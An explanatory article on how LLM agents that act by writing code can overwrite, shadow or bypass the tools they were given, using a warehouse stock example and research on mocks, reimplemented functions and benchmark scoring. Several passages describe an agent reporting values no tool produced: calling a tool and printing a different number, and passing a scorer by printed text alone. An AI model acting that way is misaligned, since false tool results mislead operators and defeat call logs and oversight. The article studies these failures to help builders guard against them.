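# When generated code overwrites the tools it was given

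## What does it mean for generated code to overwrite a tool?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a task, carries out the action it writes in reply and returns the result, and the model then writes its next action. Most agents also have tools, which are functions that the builders supply for the model to call, such as a search, a database query or a test runner. Some agents act by writing programs, and a program can define its own functions. If one of those functions has the same name as a tool, later calls to that name in the program run the model's function instead of the tool. Programmers call this overwriting or redefining. Python allows it, usually without an error or a warning.

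The pipeline is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its code and returns the results. Within the pipeline, the host is the trusted program that holds the real tools and starts the generated code. In a small system, the pipeline and host may be one Python script. The model works from a description of each tool. In smolagents, an open-source agent library, that description contains the tool's name, an explanation of what it does, the types of its inputs and the type of its output, according to Hugging Face's *Tools*.

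### Requesting a call and writing one

Suppose a warehouse gives an agent a tool named `stock_level(item)`, which reads the database and returns how many of that item are on the shelf. The agent's task is to reorder bolts if fewer than 20 remain. The real count is 12, so the agent should place an order.

A model can call the tool with a structured message, normally in JSON, a text format for data. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model the task and a description of `stock_level`. The model replies with a tool call containing the tool's name and the argument "bolts". The application runs its own function and gets 12 from the database. It sends the 12 back to the model. The model then either answers or makes another call, here the one that places the order.

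In this exchange, the model supplies a name and some arguments, and the application determines which code the name refers to. OpenAI's sample programs compare the name in the message with the names the application recognizes, and one of them raises an error if there is no match. The message has no field where the model could put a new body for `stock_level`. The model can still skip the call, or receive 12 and report something else, but it cannot change which code the name runs. The exception is a JSON call to a tool that runs programs or edits files, because the model can send code through the arguments.

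The other way is for the model to write a program that calls the tool by name. The pipeline runs the program and returns its output. For the warehouse, the model might write this:

```python
def stock_level(item):
    return 100

if stock_level("bolts") < 20:
    reorder("bolts")
```

The program's first two lines define `stock_level` as a function that returns 100 for any item. Python looks the name up in its namespace, the table that records what each name refers to, and finds this newest definition. Since 100 is not below 20, the program skips the order and finishes normally, and the agent reports that the warehouse has enough bolts. The program never queries the database, and no error message reaches the model or the operator. Without those two lines, the program would correctly read 12 from the database and place the order.

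### From ViperGPT to programmatic tool calling

Code became a common form of action for agents because it suits work with several steps. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) was an early system of this kind that answered questions about images. It gave Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, a list of vision functions such as `find` and `compute_depth`, with each function's signature (its name, inputs and output) and a short explanation, but not its implementation. Asked how many muffins each child in a photograph could fairly have, Codex wrote a program to count the muffins and the children and divide. The ordinary Python interpreter ran the program, which found eight muffins and two children. Surís and colleagues emphasised that the model could write unrestricted Python, including loops, conditions and built-in functions. This means it could also define functions of its own.

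ViperGPT wrote one program per question. CodeAct, introduced by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, let the model read the output or error from one program before writing the next. The paper compared CodeAct with JSON and plain-text actions on 17 models, using 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model of the time, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns per task with code.

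Model developers have since built the method into their own platforms under the name programmatic tool calling. One motive is cost. With JSON calls, every intermediate result passes through the model, whereas a program can fetch thousands of expense records and return only the names of the people who overspent. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the company reported that this cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.)

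The two largest platforms use a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a model writing Python that runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. When the program calls a tool, the sandbox pauses it and passes the request to the developer's application, which runs the real function and returns the result. Each request includes a field identifying the program that made it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes the same arrangement for JavaScript. A program calls, for example, `tools.get_inventory(...)`, and the application looks up the name in its own table. By late 2026 Anthropic offered the feature on models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* listed it for the GPT-6 family.

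If the real function runs outside the sandbox, in a separate process, the program cannot change its code but can still avoid calling it. When a program in the sandbox defines a local `stock_level` and calls that instead, the sandbox does not pause and the application receives no request. OpenAI also advises developers to keep writes and actions that need approval as direct calls, outside the program. In the warehouse, the application would then control the order itself, but a model that had just read a count of 100 would not request the order.

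Other systems place the tools closer to the generated code. In one option in Anthropic's guide, the developer's application runs the model's code locally, "where those functions are defined", and the guide warns that this means running untrusted code outside a sandbox. *Harness as a Language* (2026) presents a framework in which each tool is a regular Python function held in a variable in the agent's interactive session. Python normally lets a program assign a new value to a variable at any time.

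How long an overwrite lasts depends on whether the pipeline keeps the namespace between programs. OpenAI starts each program in a fresh runtime, so a false `stock_level` would vanish when the program ended. In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a notebook-like design in which functions that the agent defines in one piece of code remain available in the next. On their benchmark of long, realistic requests, GPT-5.4 passed 18.6% of tasks with one JSON call at a time, 71.5% with programs that started afresh and 80.0% with the persistent version. Two Claude models, however, did slightly better with a fresh start. When Mao and colleagues reran GPT-5.4's pieces of code in an empty namespace, 61% failed because they needed something that an earlier piece had created.

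In such a session, a `stock_level` that the model defined in its first piece of code would still run when its tenth piece called `stock_level`. Mao and colleagues consider hidden state less of a problem for agents than for people, because the agent's context contains every earlier piece of code and its output in order. They also list errors from stale variables as a limitation of their method, and expect these errors to get worse in longer sessions.

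### How the two methods compare now

Agents that write code are therefore common enough for overwriting to matter, although JSON calling remains a serious alternative. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard function-calling benchmark. A model passed a task if it made all the calls the task specified, with the right arguments.

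Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of the 14 models, but JSON was slightly ahead on average, at 78.6% against 77.0%. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, account for JSON's lead. They lost between about 20 and 27 percentage points when they wrote code. They wrote the symbol for a line break where a real line break belonged, and their longer scripts failed with syntax errors. Two of the newest models in the test, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, gained 10.6 points each.

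Code's advantage was clearest when a task needed many calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks that needed up to 70, began to omit calls at 72, and had zero accuracy at 100. With code, it could write a loop, and it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit is not inherent to JSON calling.

The test's design limits what it can show about overwriting. The tools were stand-ins that returned the arguments they were given and contacted no outside service, and the scorer identified the model's calls from the program's printed output. A program that printed the expected text without calling the stand-in would have earned the same mark. Patel and colleagues do not report that any model did this, but their accuracy figures measure whether models can express the right calls in code, not whether an answer in real use would depend on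 what the tool returned.

### Three things a pipeline may want to guarantee

A builder who wants an agent's tools to be trustworthy may mean any of three things: the tool's code is unchanged, the call reached the tool, or the result the agent reports came from the tool. A pipeline can guarantee one of these without guaranteeing the others.

In the warehouse program above, the original `stock_level` still exists on the host, and its code is unchanged. But the call never reached it, so the 100 in the agent's report did not come from the database. If the host keeps a call log, which is its own record of tool calls with their arguments and results, the log has no entry for bolts.

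The program could also call the real `stock_level`, receive 12 and print 100. The tool's code is unchanged and the log shows a proper call with the right result, but the report is false. Or, if the generated code runs in the same process as the tools, it could alter the original function to return 100 to every caller. The call would still reach the tool and the reported number would still come from it. The only guarantee to fail would be that the tool's code is unchanged.

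Patel and colleagues observed something close to a missing call. When a task required models to look up a set of countries and rank them by population, the models often skipped the lookups and gave the correct ranking from their own knowledge. The scorer accepted these answers, so Patel and colleagues counted the calls separately.

They also print a program that called a tool but did not use its result. The task was to compute the circumference of a circle with one tool and pass it to another. The program called the circumference tool, ignored the result, calculated the circumference itself and passed on its own figure. This is weak evidence about how models behave with real tools, because the stand-in for the circumference tool returned only the radius, so the program had no circumference to use. But it does show how a record can list the correct calls even when no tool produced the value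 that was passed on.

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, treat such failures as a class. Before a program runs, their method has a language model check it against a list of requirements drawn from the tool documentation. One group of requirements is that the program call the documented tool "rather than reimplementing equivalent logic". Another is that the values it uses come from tool results or from the task itself, and a third covers the form of the final output. LeVine and colleagues point out that programs that violate these requirements still run to completion without an error. Only some faults in the remaining group, which concerns arguments, stop the program.

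LeVine and colleagues' results suggest that run-time errors are a poor guide to this class of failure. On Wang and colleagues' 82-task benchmark, seven models solved an average of 62% of tasks with a single attempt at the code. Running the program and letting the model revise it after errors raised the average to 74%. Checking and repairing the program before it ran raised it to 86%. LeVine and colleagues attribute the gap between 74% and 86% to programs that were wrong but finished normally. These figures do not measure overwriting alone, because a program can reimplement a tool under a new name, and the benchmark also includes failures from badly chosen arguments and outputs of the wrong shape.

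### Failures that resemble overwriting

Models also call tools that do not exist. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, notes that code-writing models often invent functions, especially for libraries that were rare in their training data. This failure tends to be visible. In a forum thread titled *I’m trying to run this piece of code that i have found*, a smolagents user posted the error that stopped an agent's program when it called `fibonacci`, which nobody had supplied. According to the error message, the name was neither an allowed tool nor "defined/imported in the preceding code". That wording implies that the program would have passed the check if it had first defined `fibonacci` itself. Such a definition would not affect any existing tool, but the same code would replace a supplied tool if it used that tool's name, such as `stock_level`.

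Wrong arguments are a more ordinary problem. When Anthropic announced programmatic tool calling, it named choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect parameters as the most common failures. An agent that called `stock_level` with "nuts" when the task concerned bolts would get the correct stock level for the wrong item. Like an overwrite, such a mistake can produce no error. LeVine and colleagues describe a travel program that passed "-pool" as a hotel preference, apparently to exclude hotels with pools. The tool did not support exclusions, but the program would have run without an error. But a wrong argument still reaches the host, where a call log can record it.

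With a malicious tool, the danger comes from whoever supplied the function, not from the agent's generated code. Hugging Face warns smolagents users to inspect any tool downloaded from its public Hub before loading it, as they would a software package. If the warehouse installed a `stock_level` that an attacker had written to return 100, the agent could call it exactly as intended. The tool's code would be unchanged since installation, the call would reach it, and the reported result would come from it, but the warehouse would still run out of bolts.

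## What happens when a program redefines a function it was given?

Python treats a tool like any other function. When a pipeline gives a program `stock_level`, it creates a link, called a binding, between that name and a function. If the program binds the name to something else, what the next call runs depends on where Python stores the new binding and the order in which it searches for names.

The Python documentation's *Function definitions* describes `def` as a statement that, when executed, builds a function object and binds the function's name to it in the current local namespace. The Python documentation's *Execution model* lists other constructs that bind names, including assignments, imports, function parameters and `for` loops. Some of these can replace a tool by accident. After the loop `for stock_level in [12, 40]:` finishes, `stock_level` refers to the number 40. The line `from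 inventory import *` binds the names in the `inventory` module, apart from those that begin with an underscore. If that module contains a `stock_level`, the import replaces the tool even though the program's text never mentions it. Python gives no warning because programs rebind names all the time, as a loop does on every pass.

### Where Python looks for a name

```python
def make_check(minimum):
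    def check(item):
        print(item, stock_level(item) < minimum)
    return check
```

The line that begins with `print` uses names from four places. `item` is local to `check`, `minimum` belongs to the enclosing function `make_check`, `stock_level` is global, and `print` is one of Python's built-in functions. Python searches these places in that order and uses the first match. If it finds none, it raises a `NameError`.

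A pipeline that runs generated code in its own process often stores the tools as global names. Redefining a tool globally then affects every function that looks up its name among those globals, while redefining it inside a function affects only that function and any nested inside it. Python checks built-in names last, so if a program defines its own `len` or `print`, Python finds that version first.

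### What `exec` does with its dictionaries

Python's `exec` function runs a string of code. The host can pass it two dictionaries, one for global names and one for local names. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions*, if the host passes only one dictionary, `exec` uses it for both. The tools and the program's own definitions then share that dictionary. It can hold only one entry called `stock_level`, so a `def` with that name replaces the tool's entry.

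With two dictionaries, the result is more complicated. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, a framework for agents built on small models, describe their Python session with the equation

S' = exec(c, N, S)

where c is the code, S holds the session's variables before the code runs, and S' holds them afterwards. In EffGen, N contains a restricted set of built-in functions. Another pipeline could put its tools there too. Suppose N contains the real `stock_level` and S is empty. If the model's code defines `stock_level`, the new function goes into S and N stays the same. Code at the top level of the program, outside any function, searches S before N, so it finds the model's version.

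This is shadowing, since both functions still exist. Running `del stock_level` would remove the entry from S and make the tool visible again. With a single dictionary, the same statement would leave no entry, and the next call would raise a `NameError`.

Code inside functions does not search S. The documentation compares the two-dictionary arrangement to a class definition, where names assigned in the class body are not in scope inside its functions. In a short example from Chatham (2024), *Suggest always calling exec with a globals argument and no locals argument*, a program defines `f`, calls it successfully, then defines `g`, which also calls `f`. Calling `g` raises a `NameError` because `g` looks for `f` in the global dictionary, but `f` is in the local one.

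If N already contains a tool with the same name, the error disappears:

```python
def stock_level(item):
    return 100

def needs_order(item):
    return stock_level(item) < 20

print(stock_level("bolts"))    # 100, from the model's function
print(needs_order("bolts"))    # True, because the tool returned 12
```

The program used two different functions under the same name. It prints a count of 100 bolts and also determines that the warehouse should order more. The host's call log contains a real query for bolts, but the printed count did not come from that query.

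Chatham's change to the documentation advised most users to pass only the global dictionary. That prevents the confusion, but the model's `stock_level` then replaces the tool inside functions as well as outside them.

A program can overwrite a tool even when the tool is kept in N, because a function that declares `global stock_level` can assign a new value to that name in N. EffGen's restrictions do not address this, because they limit what the code can reach. Srivastava and colleagues remove seven built-in functions, including `open` and `eval`, and allow imports from only 12 modules, but a `def` or an assignment needs none of the removed functions. They also describe removing `__builtins__`, the entry through which code finds the built-in functions. Removing it would not be enough by itself to block access to them, because, according to the Python documentation, `exec` inserts a reference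 to the full set if the global dictionary has no such entry.

A host program may also expose more names than its developers intended. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, has an experimental Python tool that by default passes `globals()`, the dictionary of names in the tool's own module. Those names include `sanitize_input`, a function that cleans up the model's code before it runs. Generated code that defines its own `sanitize_input` replaces the host's function if `exec` writes into that same dictionary, but if the software copies the dictionary first, only the copy changes.

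### Defining a function with the tool's name

Suppose the host passes one dictionary with the tools already in it. A `def` takes effect when Python reaches it, so its position matters:

```python
bolts = stock_level("bolts")    # 12, from the database

def stock_level(item):
    return 100

nuts = stock_level("nuts")      # 100, from the model's function
```

The count for bolts is real and the count for nuts is false, but nothing in the program's output shows that the two numbers came from different sources. If the `def` were inside an `if` block that never ran, both counts would be real.

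Whether the program raises an error depends on how closely the new function imitates the old one. If the real tool returned a record with a count and a shelf number, and the model's version returned only the number 100, a later line that read the shelf number would raise an error. If the replacement takes the same arguments and returns the same type of value, the redefinition causes no error.

The real function remains available to anything that still refers to it. The host may have its own reference, and the program could have saved one by writing `query = stock_level` before the `def`. In that case `query("nuts")` would still read the database.

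### Assigning a result to the tool's name

A program can also lose a tool through a poor choice of variable name:

```python
stock_level = stock_level("bolts")
if stock_level < 20:
    reorder("bolts")

stock_level("nuts")    # TypeError: 'int' object is not callable
```

Python evaluates the right-hand side of the assignment first, so it calls the real tool, gets 12 and then binds the tool's name to that number. The comparison works and the program correctly orders bolts. The next call to the tool fails because its name now refers to the number 12, which Python cannot call.

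The program raises an error only when it next tries to call the overwritten tool, which may be after it has taken an action that the agent cannot undo. If it never calls the tool again, no error occurs and its answer is correct. Here the program has already placed an order before it fails. If the agent corrected the last line and reran the whole program in a fresh process, it would order the bolts twice, unless `reorder` guards against duplicates. In a session that kept its variables, the second run would stop at the first line, because `stock_level` would still be 12.

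### Assigning inside a function

The same assignment inside a function fails before it can reach the tool:

```python
def check_bolts():
    stock_level = stock_level("bolts")
    return stock_level < 20

check_bolts()    # UnboundLocalError
```

The reason is a rule that the Python documentation calls subtle. If a function binds a name anywhere in its body, Python treats every use of that name in the body as local, unless the function declares otherwise. The call on the right-hand side therefore refers to a local `stock_level` that has no value yet, and Python does not look for the global tool instead.

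*understanding unboundlocalerror in python* (2011) compares two ways to add an item to a global list from inside a function. `lst.append(5)` works because it only changes the list, but `lst += [5]` raises an `UnboundLocalError` because it also binds the name `lst`.

This error is easy to notice and does no lasting harm, since the global name still refers to the tool. If the model tries to fix it by adding `global stock_level` to the function, the error goes away and the function returns the right answer. But the assignment now binds the global name to 12, so the next call to `stock_level` anywhere in the program fails.

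Error handling can also make the failure silent. `UnboundLocalError` is a type of `NameError`, and a cautious program might catch `NameError` in case the tool is missing:

```python
def check_bolts():
    try:
        stock_level = stock_level("bolts")
    except NameError:
        stock_level = 100
    return stock_level < 20
```

This function always uses the fallback value, even when the tool is working. It therefore always returns `False`, so the warehouse never orders bolts.

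### Replacing a function inside a module

Some pipelines supply tools as modules, which are files of code that a program imports. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes one such framework. Each agent has a persistent session in IPython, an interactive version of Python, and imports its installed tools as modules. If the warehouse's tools were in a module named `warehouse`, generated code could replace one of them like this:

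```python
import warehouse
warehouse.stock_level = lambda item: 100
```

`lambda` creates a small function without a `def`. Replacing `warehouse.stock_level` this way is called monkey patching. The program changes the module object, which other code in the same process normally shares, rather than rebinding a name of its own. If the host runs in that process and later calls `warehouse.stock_level("bolts")`, it also gets 100.

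The change also affects functions inside the module. Suppose `warehouse.reorder` calls `stock_level` to check the count before it places an order. It looks up `stock_level` in the module's global names and finds the replacement, so it may not place an order that the warehouse needs. However, code that ran `from warehouse import stock_level` before the change still reads the database, because it has its own reference to the original function.

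Python raises no error for any of this. Its documentation even tells anyone who wants to override a built-in function to import the `builtins` module and modify its attributes. A patch of this kind is therefore a silent failure that affects more code than a `def` in the program's own namespace. In Prime Agent, each subagent's code runs in a separate process, its own IPython kernel, so a patch in the parent's memory should not affect a subagent unless the parent also changed the module's file.

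### A helper that picks up the new version

An overwrite can change the behaviour of code that the model wrote earlier and never touched again:

```python
def needs_order(item):
    return stock_level(item) < 20

needs_order("bolts")    # True, from the real count of 12

def stock_level(item):
    return 100

needs_order("bolts")    # False
```

`needs_order` now returns a different answer, although its code hasn't changed, because Python looks up a global name when the function runs, not when it is defined. In the documentation's example, a program sets a global variable `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, changes `i` to 42 and then calls the function, which prints 42. This failure is also silent, and it can mislead anyone who tested the helper before the overwrite.

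Redefining a function doesn't affect every function that calls it. According to the Python documentation, a function looks up global names in the namespace where it was defined, wherever it is called from. A helper defined in the host's own module therefore looks up `stock_level` in that module. Generated code that defines a new `stock_level` in a separate dictionary does not affect the helper, but code that replaces `stock_level` in the host's module does.

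Some of these outcomes change when N and S are separate dictionaries. The table assumes that the tools are in N and that the program does not use a `global` statement.

| Generated code | One dictionary | Separate N and S |
|---|---|---|
| `def stock_level` at the top level | Silent: later calls run the model's function | Silent: only top-level calls run the model's function |
| `stock_level = stock_level("bolts")` at the top level | Loud at the next call | Loud at the next top-level call; calls inside functions reach the tool |
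| The same assignment inside a function | Loud when the function runs | Loud when the function runs |
| `warehouse.stock_level = ...` | Silent: calls through the module run the replacement | Silent: calls through the module run the replacement |
| A helper, followed by a new `def stock_level` | Silent: the helper runs the model's function | The helper still reaches the tool |

According to the Python documentation's *What’s new in Python 3.15*, the host can pass a `frozendict`, a dictionary that cannot change, as the global namespace. If the global namespace N and the local namespace S are separate dictionaries, this would protect the entries in N, but a top-level `def` would still create a `stock_level` in S and hide the tool from top-level code.

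### Sessions that remember and processes that forget

In a persistent session, the S' left by one piece of code becomes the S for the next. If c₉ is the code in turn 9, the pipeline runs S₉ = exec(c₉, N, S₈). With a fresh start, it replaces S₈ with an empty dictionary and runs exec(c₉, N, {}), so nothing carries over from earlier turns.

Suppose the agent defines a `stock_level` in turn 2 that returns 100, to test a loop without querying the database. In turn 9 it writes `stock_level("bolts")` for its final answer. In a persistent session, that call runs the test version from turn 2. If turn 9 starts in a fresh session, the call queries the database. The code from turn 9 is correct when read alone, so a reviewer or automated check that examines each piece separately would find nothing wrong.

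I-PTC, the notebook-like system from Mao and colleagues, creates one dictionary when the agent first runs code and reuses it for the rest of the task. It runs code statement by statement, so completed work, including any overwrite, survives if a later statement fails. If the agent overwrites `stock_level` with a fake version on line 1 and the code crashes on line 10, the agent may rewrite the code without that definition and assume it is gone, even though it is still in the dictionary. Ordinary `exec` with a persistent dictionary has the same effect, since an error does not undo earlier bindings.

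Agents rely on this memory. Mao and colleagues measured how much code needed earlier state and found the highest rate, 67.1%, on tasks where a tool failed temporarily and the agent had to recover. Persistence also reduced new tool calls. GPT-5.4 made an average of 8 calls to answer a user's follow-up question with I-PTC, and about 31 with programs that started afresh. This saves time if the stored results are real, but if one of them came from an overwritten tool, the agent has fewer chances to get the true value.

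The accuracy gained from persistence alone may be modest. I-PTC's lead over fresh programs in the main comparison comes partly from other features, such as a way to look up tool descriptions when needed. Mao and colleagues tested persistence separately on two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It raised the average pass rate in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but several of those gains were within the normal variation between runs. The benchmark checks the final answer and the final state of the simulated services, not the agent's variables, so these results do not show whether any agent overwrote a tool.

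Mao and colleagues worried less about hidden state because the agent can see all its earlier code. But the agent can see that code only while it remains in the model's context. Long-running agents often use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. *Prime Agent* combines a persistent session with compaction. If a summary left out the definition from turn 2, the function would still be in the session, but nothing in the context would show that the model had written it.

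Some frameworks offer both arrangements. OpenJarvis' *repl* describes one tool that keeps variables, functions and imports between calls, and another that runs each piece of code in a fresh process. The persistent tool holds 16 sessions by default and discards the least recently used one when it needs room, so a redefined function could be lost partway through a task if other sessions were used more recently.

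Starting a fresh process adds a short delay. In EffGen, a trivial program took about 0.001 milliseconds in the persistent session and a median of 28 milliseconds in a new sandboxed process. Srivastava and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for tasks that run code only a few times, and suggest a persistent process for heavier use.

If the host clears the dictionary S but continues in the same process, a top-level `def` from turn 2 disappears, but a patched `warehouse.stock_level` remains because Python keeps imported modules in memory and reuses them at the next import. Starting a new process removes the patch too. Neither step undoes effects the overwrite has already had, such as a false count in the model's context or a report that the program saved to a file.

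### How JavaScript differs

Some agents write JavaScript, which can raise an error on some overwrites that Python would allow. Mao and colleagues report that in July 2026 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an experimental mode that ran the model's JavaScript in a fresh sandbox for each call.

If the host declares a tool with `const`, assigning a new value to the name raises a `TypeError`. Declaring the name again in the same scope is a syntax error, which stops the program before its first line runs. But a function or block inside the program can declare its own `stock_level`, and calls there will silently use it. Inside a function, `const stock_level = stock_level("bolts")` raises a `ReferenceError`, for much the same reason that Python raises an `UnboundLocalError`.

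If a tool isn't declared with `const`, redefining it can affect more calls in JavaScript than in Python. JavaScript sets up a program's top-level function declarations before it runs the first line. If the tool is an ordinary global function and the program declares another with the same name, even calls written above the declaration run the model's version. In a JavaScript version of the bolts and nuts example, both counts would therefore be false.

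Many pipelines place their tools in an object and have the program call `tools.stock_level("bolts")`. Declaring `tools` with `const` prevents the program from reassigning that name, but the program can still replace the function inside the object. `Object.freeze(tools)` prevents that as well. In JavaScript's strict mode, assigning to a property of the frozen object raises a `TypeError`. Outside strict mode, JavaScript ignores the assignment without an error, and later calls still reach the real tool. Even when the object is frozen, the program can declare its own `stock_level` function and call that instead of `tools.stock_level`.

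## Why would a model write a function it already has?

At least five things could lead a model to overwrite a tool that its prompt has just described. The model may complete a function that looks unfinished, replace a tool that is slow or broken, assume that the tool doesn't exist, overlook it in the prompt, or pick its name by accident. Training may also reward some overwrites, which the next section covers.

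The studies relevant to these causes measured related behaviour, such as rewriting existing code or adding mocks to tests. They did not count how often models redefine a working tool.

### Completing a function that looks unfinished

A tool description that leaves out the function's code can look like a programming exercise. HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python problems, gives a model a function's signature and a short description, and the model has to write the body. A model that reads `def stock_level(item):` followed by a tool description might write the body too. Much of the example code in training data is also self-contained, so a model may have learned to define whatever its program uses.

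Models sometimes write a function from scratch when one already exists. *In Line with Context* (2026) describes a method for writing code inside an existing project. The model first writes a draft, which may reimplement something the project already has. The software then uses the draft to look for existing functions that the final version could call.

If models write their own version of a function because they can't see its body, showing them the body should help. The closest test is in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave coding agents 75 series of five tasks in real Python libraries, where the later tasks called for functions that the agent had written for the earlier ones. In one experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, they varied what the prompt contained about those functions, which were always available in the project's files.

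When the prompt gave no information about earlier functions, the agent called 30.0% of those that a reference solution used. The share was 67.8% when the prompt listed the functions' names, signatures and behaviour, and 29.2% when it included their full source code. By the fifth task, 94.7% of the series in the source-code condition contained a rewritten version of an existing function, compared with 69.3% in the list condition.

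These results are the opposite of what the missing-body explanation predicts. But the prompt with the list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, unlike the prompt with the source code, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. Their experiment shows that seeing the code was not enough to make the agent call it, but it does not show that seeing the code made the agent less likely to call it.

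Similarly, *AmadeusGPT* (2023), a system for analysing animal behaviour, gave GPT-3.5 only the documentation for each function, partly because the model invented functions when it saw too many implementation details. It is still plausible that models rewrite tools because they cannot see the function bodies, but the most closely related evidence does not support this.

### Replacing a tool that is missing or slow

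Programmers often replace functions when they write tests. A test that used the warehouse's real database would be slow, and its result would change with the stock. A programmer might therefore use a mock of `stock_level` that always returns 12. A model that has learned this habit could apply it during a real task, especially if the tool has just timed out.

Coding agents do write mocks. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They identified agents' commits by author and co-author names, and mocks by new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Of the 11,035 agent commits that changed tests, 3,934 (36%) added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests.

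Part of that gap reflects differences between projects. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same project, the difference was negligible in projects with 10 to 49 agent commits. In projects with at least 50, the median was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which they classify as a small effect. The true gap could differ somewhat, because any commit an agent wrote without credit would count as someone else's.

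Instructions may affect how often agents write mocks. In its instruction file, the browser-use project told agents never to mock anything in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks there, two of which seemed to break the rule. Home Assistant told agents to mock external services, and 61 of its 87 agent test commits added mocks. Two projects are too few to establish an effect, particularly since software that depends on many outside services needs more mocks anyway.

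A mock can also run without an error and still behave differently from the original. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, took 165 sets of tests for Java and Python projects, removed the code that created and checked the mocks, and asked six models and three coding agents to write the missing parts. The agents could not see the code of the functions they had to imitate, just as an agent often cannot see a tool's code.

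The agents' Python tests passed 86% of the time on average, but the responses they programmed into their mocks scored only 49% for agreement with the reference tests, on a measure that penalises wrong and missing responses. The agents scored 69% for mocking the right function, so many of the mistakes were in the value the mock returned or the error it raised. Some of the shortfall came from agents that ran out of time, and a response that differs from the reference is not always wrong. Still, a passing test was weak evidence that a mock behaved like the real function.

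Ning and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. A tool that keeps timing out fits that description. It is well established that agents write mocks in tests, but only plausible that they carry the habit into real tasks when a tool fails. A mock is usually what the programmer wants in a test file, but the same function could prevent a necessary order in the warehouse.

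### Assuming that a tool does not exist

A model may also be wrong about what its program can use. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to fix software. They looked for calls that relied on something that did not exist, such as a missing file or an undefined function. After automated screening, two researchers independently checked the candidates, and a third settled disagreements.

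They confirmed 9,595 such calls out of 120,801, or about 8%. Wrong assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43.3% of the confirmed calls, and wrong assumptions about Python packages and names accounted for 41.9%. The second group included unavailable imports (24.5% of the confirmed calls) and functions or other names that did not exist when the program ran (17.5%).

This shows that models often make wrong assumptions about a namespace, but the agents assumed that something existed when it did not. An agent that redefines `stock_level` for this reason makes the opposite mistake of assuming that an existing function is missing. The screening started from failed commands and error messages, so it could not have found that mistake in a program that ran normally.

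An agent could overwrite a tool because it first tested its program where the tool was missing. In an ordinary terminal, for example, the warehouse tools are not loaded, so the program stops with a `NameError` and the agent adds its own `stock_level`. If it later runs the same file in the session that has the tools, the file overwrites the real function. Some error messages, such as the smolagents one about `fibonacci`, even point towards defining the missing function.

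Better information might prevent this. Shan and colleagues built StateMirror, which checks a proposed action before it runs and warns the agent about anything missing. In a controlled test, agents corrected 95.0% of the faulty calls after a warning. But StateMirror looks for missing things, so it would probably not warn about a program that defines its own `stock_level`, where nothing is missing.

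### Overlooking a tool in the prompt

Even when a prompt describes a tool correctly, the model may not use the information. In an early example, *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) asked ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 to write a program for a robot arm that would pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. The prompt listed the functions the program could use and the size of each container, and told the model not to use any other functions it thought might exist.

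Each model tried ten times, and none of the 30 programs completed the task. The programs often contained made-up measurements instead of the ones in the prompt. Some added steps that the supplied `pour` function already handled, and one called a function that didn't exist. Adding a general instruction not to ignore the supplied information did not solve the problem. Chen and Huang got better results with two specific changes. They supplied a function that looked up the measurements, and they repeated the important constraints next to the task. ChatGPT then succeeded in six of its ten attempts and LLaMA-2 in four.

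Those models are now very old, and the study used only one task. In the main experiment of a much more recent study, Ma and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, in two agent systems. The prompt listed the functions the agent had written earlier and encouraged it to reuse them. The agents opened the code of at least 98.9% of the relevant functions but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them, depending on the model and system. The average share called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth.

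Each task began in a new session, so long conversations cannot explain the decline. The agents also found the functions, although opening a single line of a function counted as reading it. Some of the missed calls may have been reasonable, since a program can be correct without following the reference solution, but many led to duplicate code. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the series contained a rewritten version of an existing function, while the share of tests that passed barely changed.

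Ma and colleagues counted it as a failure to reuse an existing function when an agent wrote a local one with the same name. Their figures may therefore include some overwrites, but the researchers do not report how many. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) lists similar defects in model-written code, including cases where a model retrieved the right code and then ignored it.

There is strong evidence that models fail to use functions they have been shown. It is harder to tell from the finished code whether the models overlook these functions or decide to write their own.

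### Choosing the same name by accident

A good tool name describes what the tool does, which also makes it a natural name for a variable. A model that writes `stock_level = stock_level("bolts")` may only be storing the result. It can also choose the name independently, since `stock_level` is an obvious name for a small function that extracts the stock level from a supplier's email.

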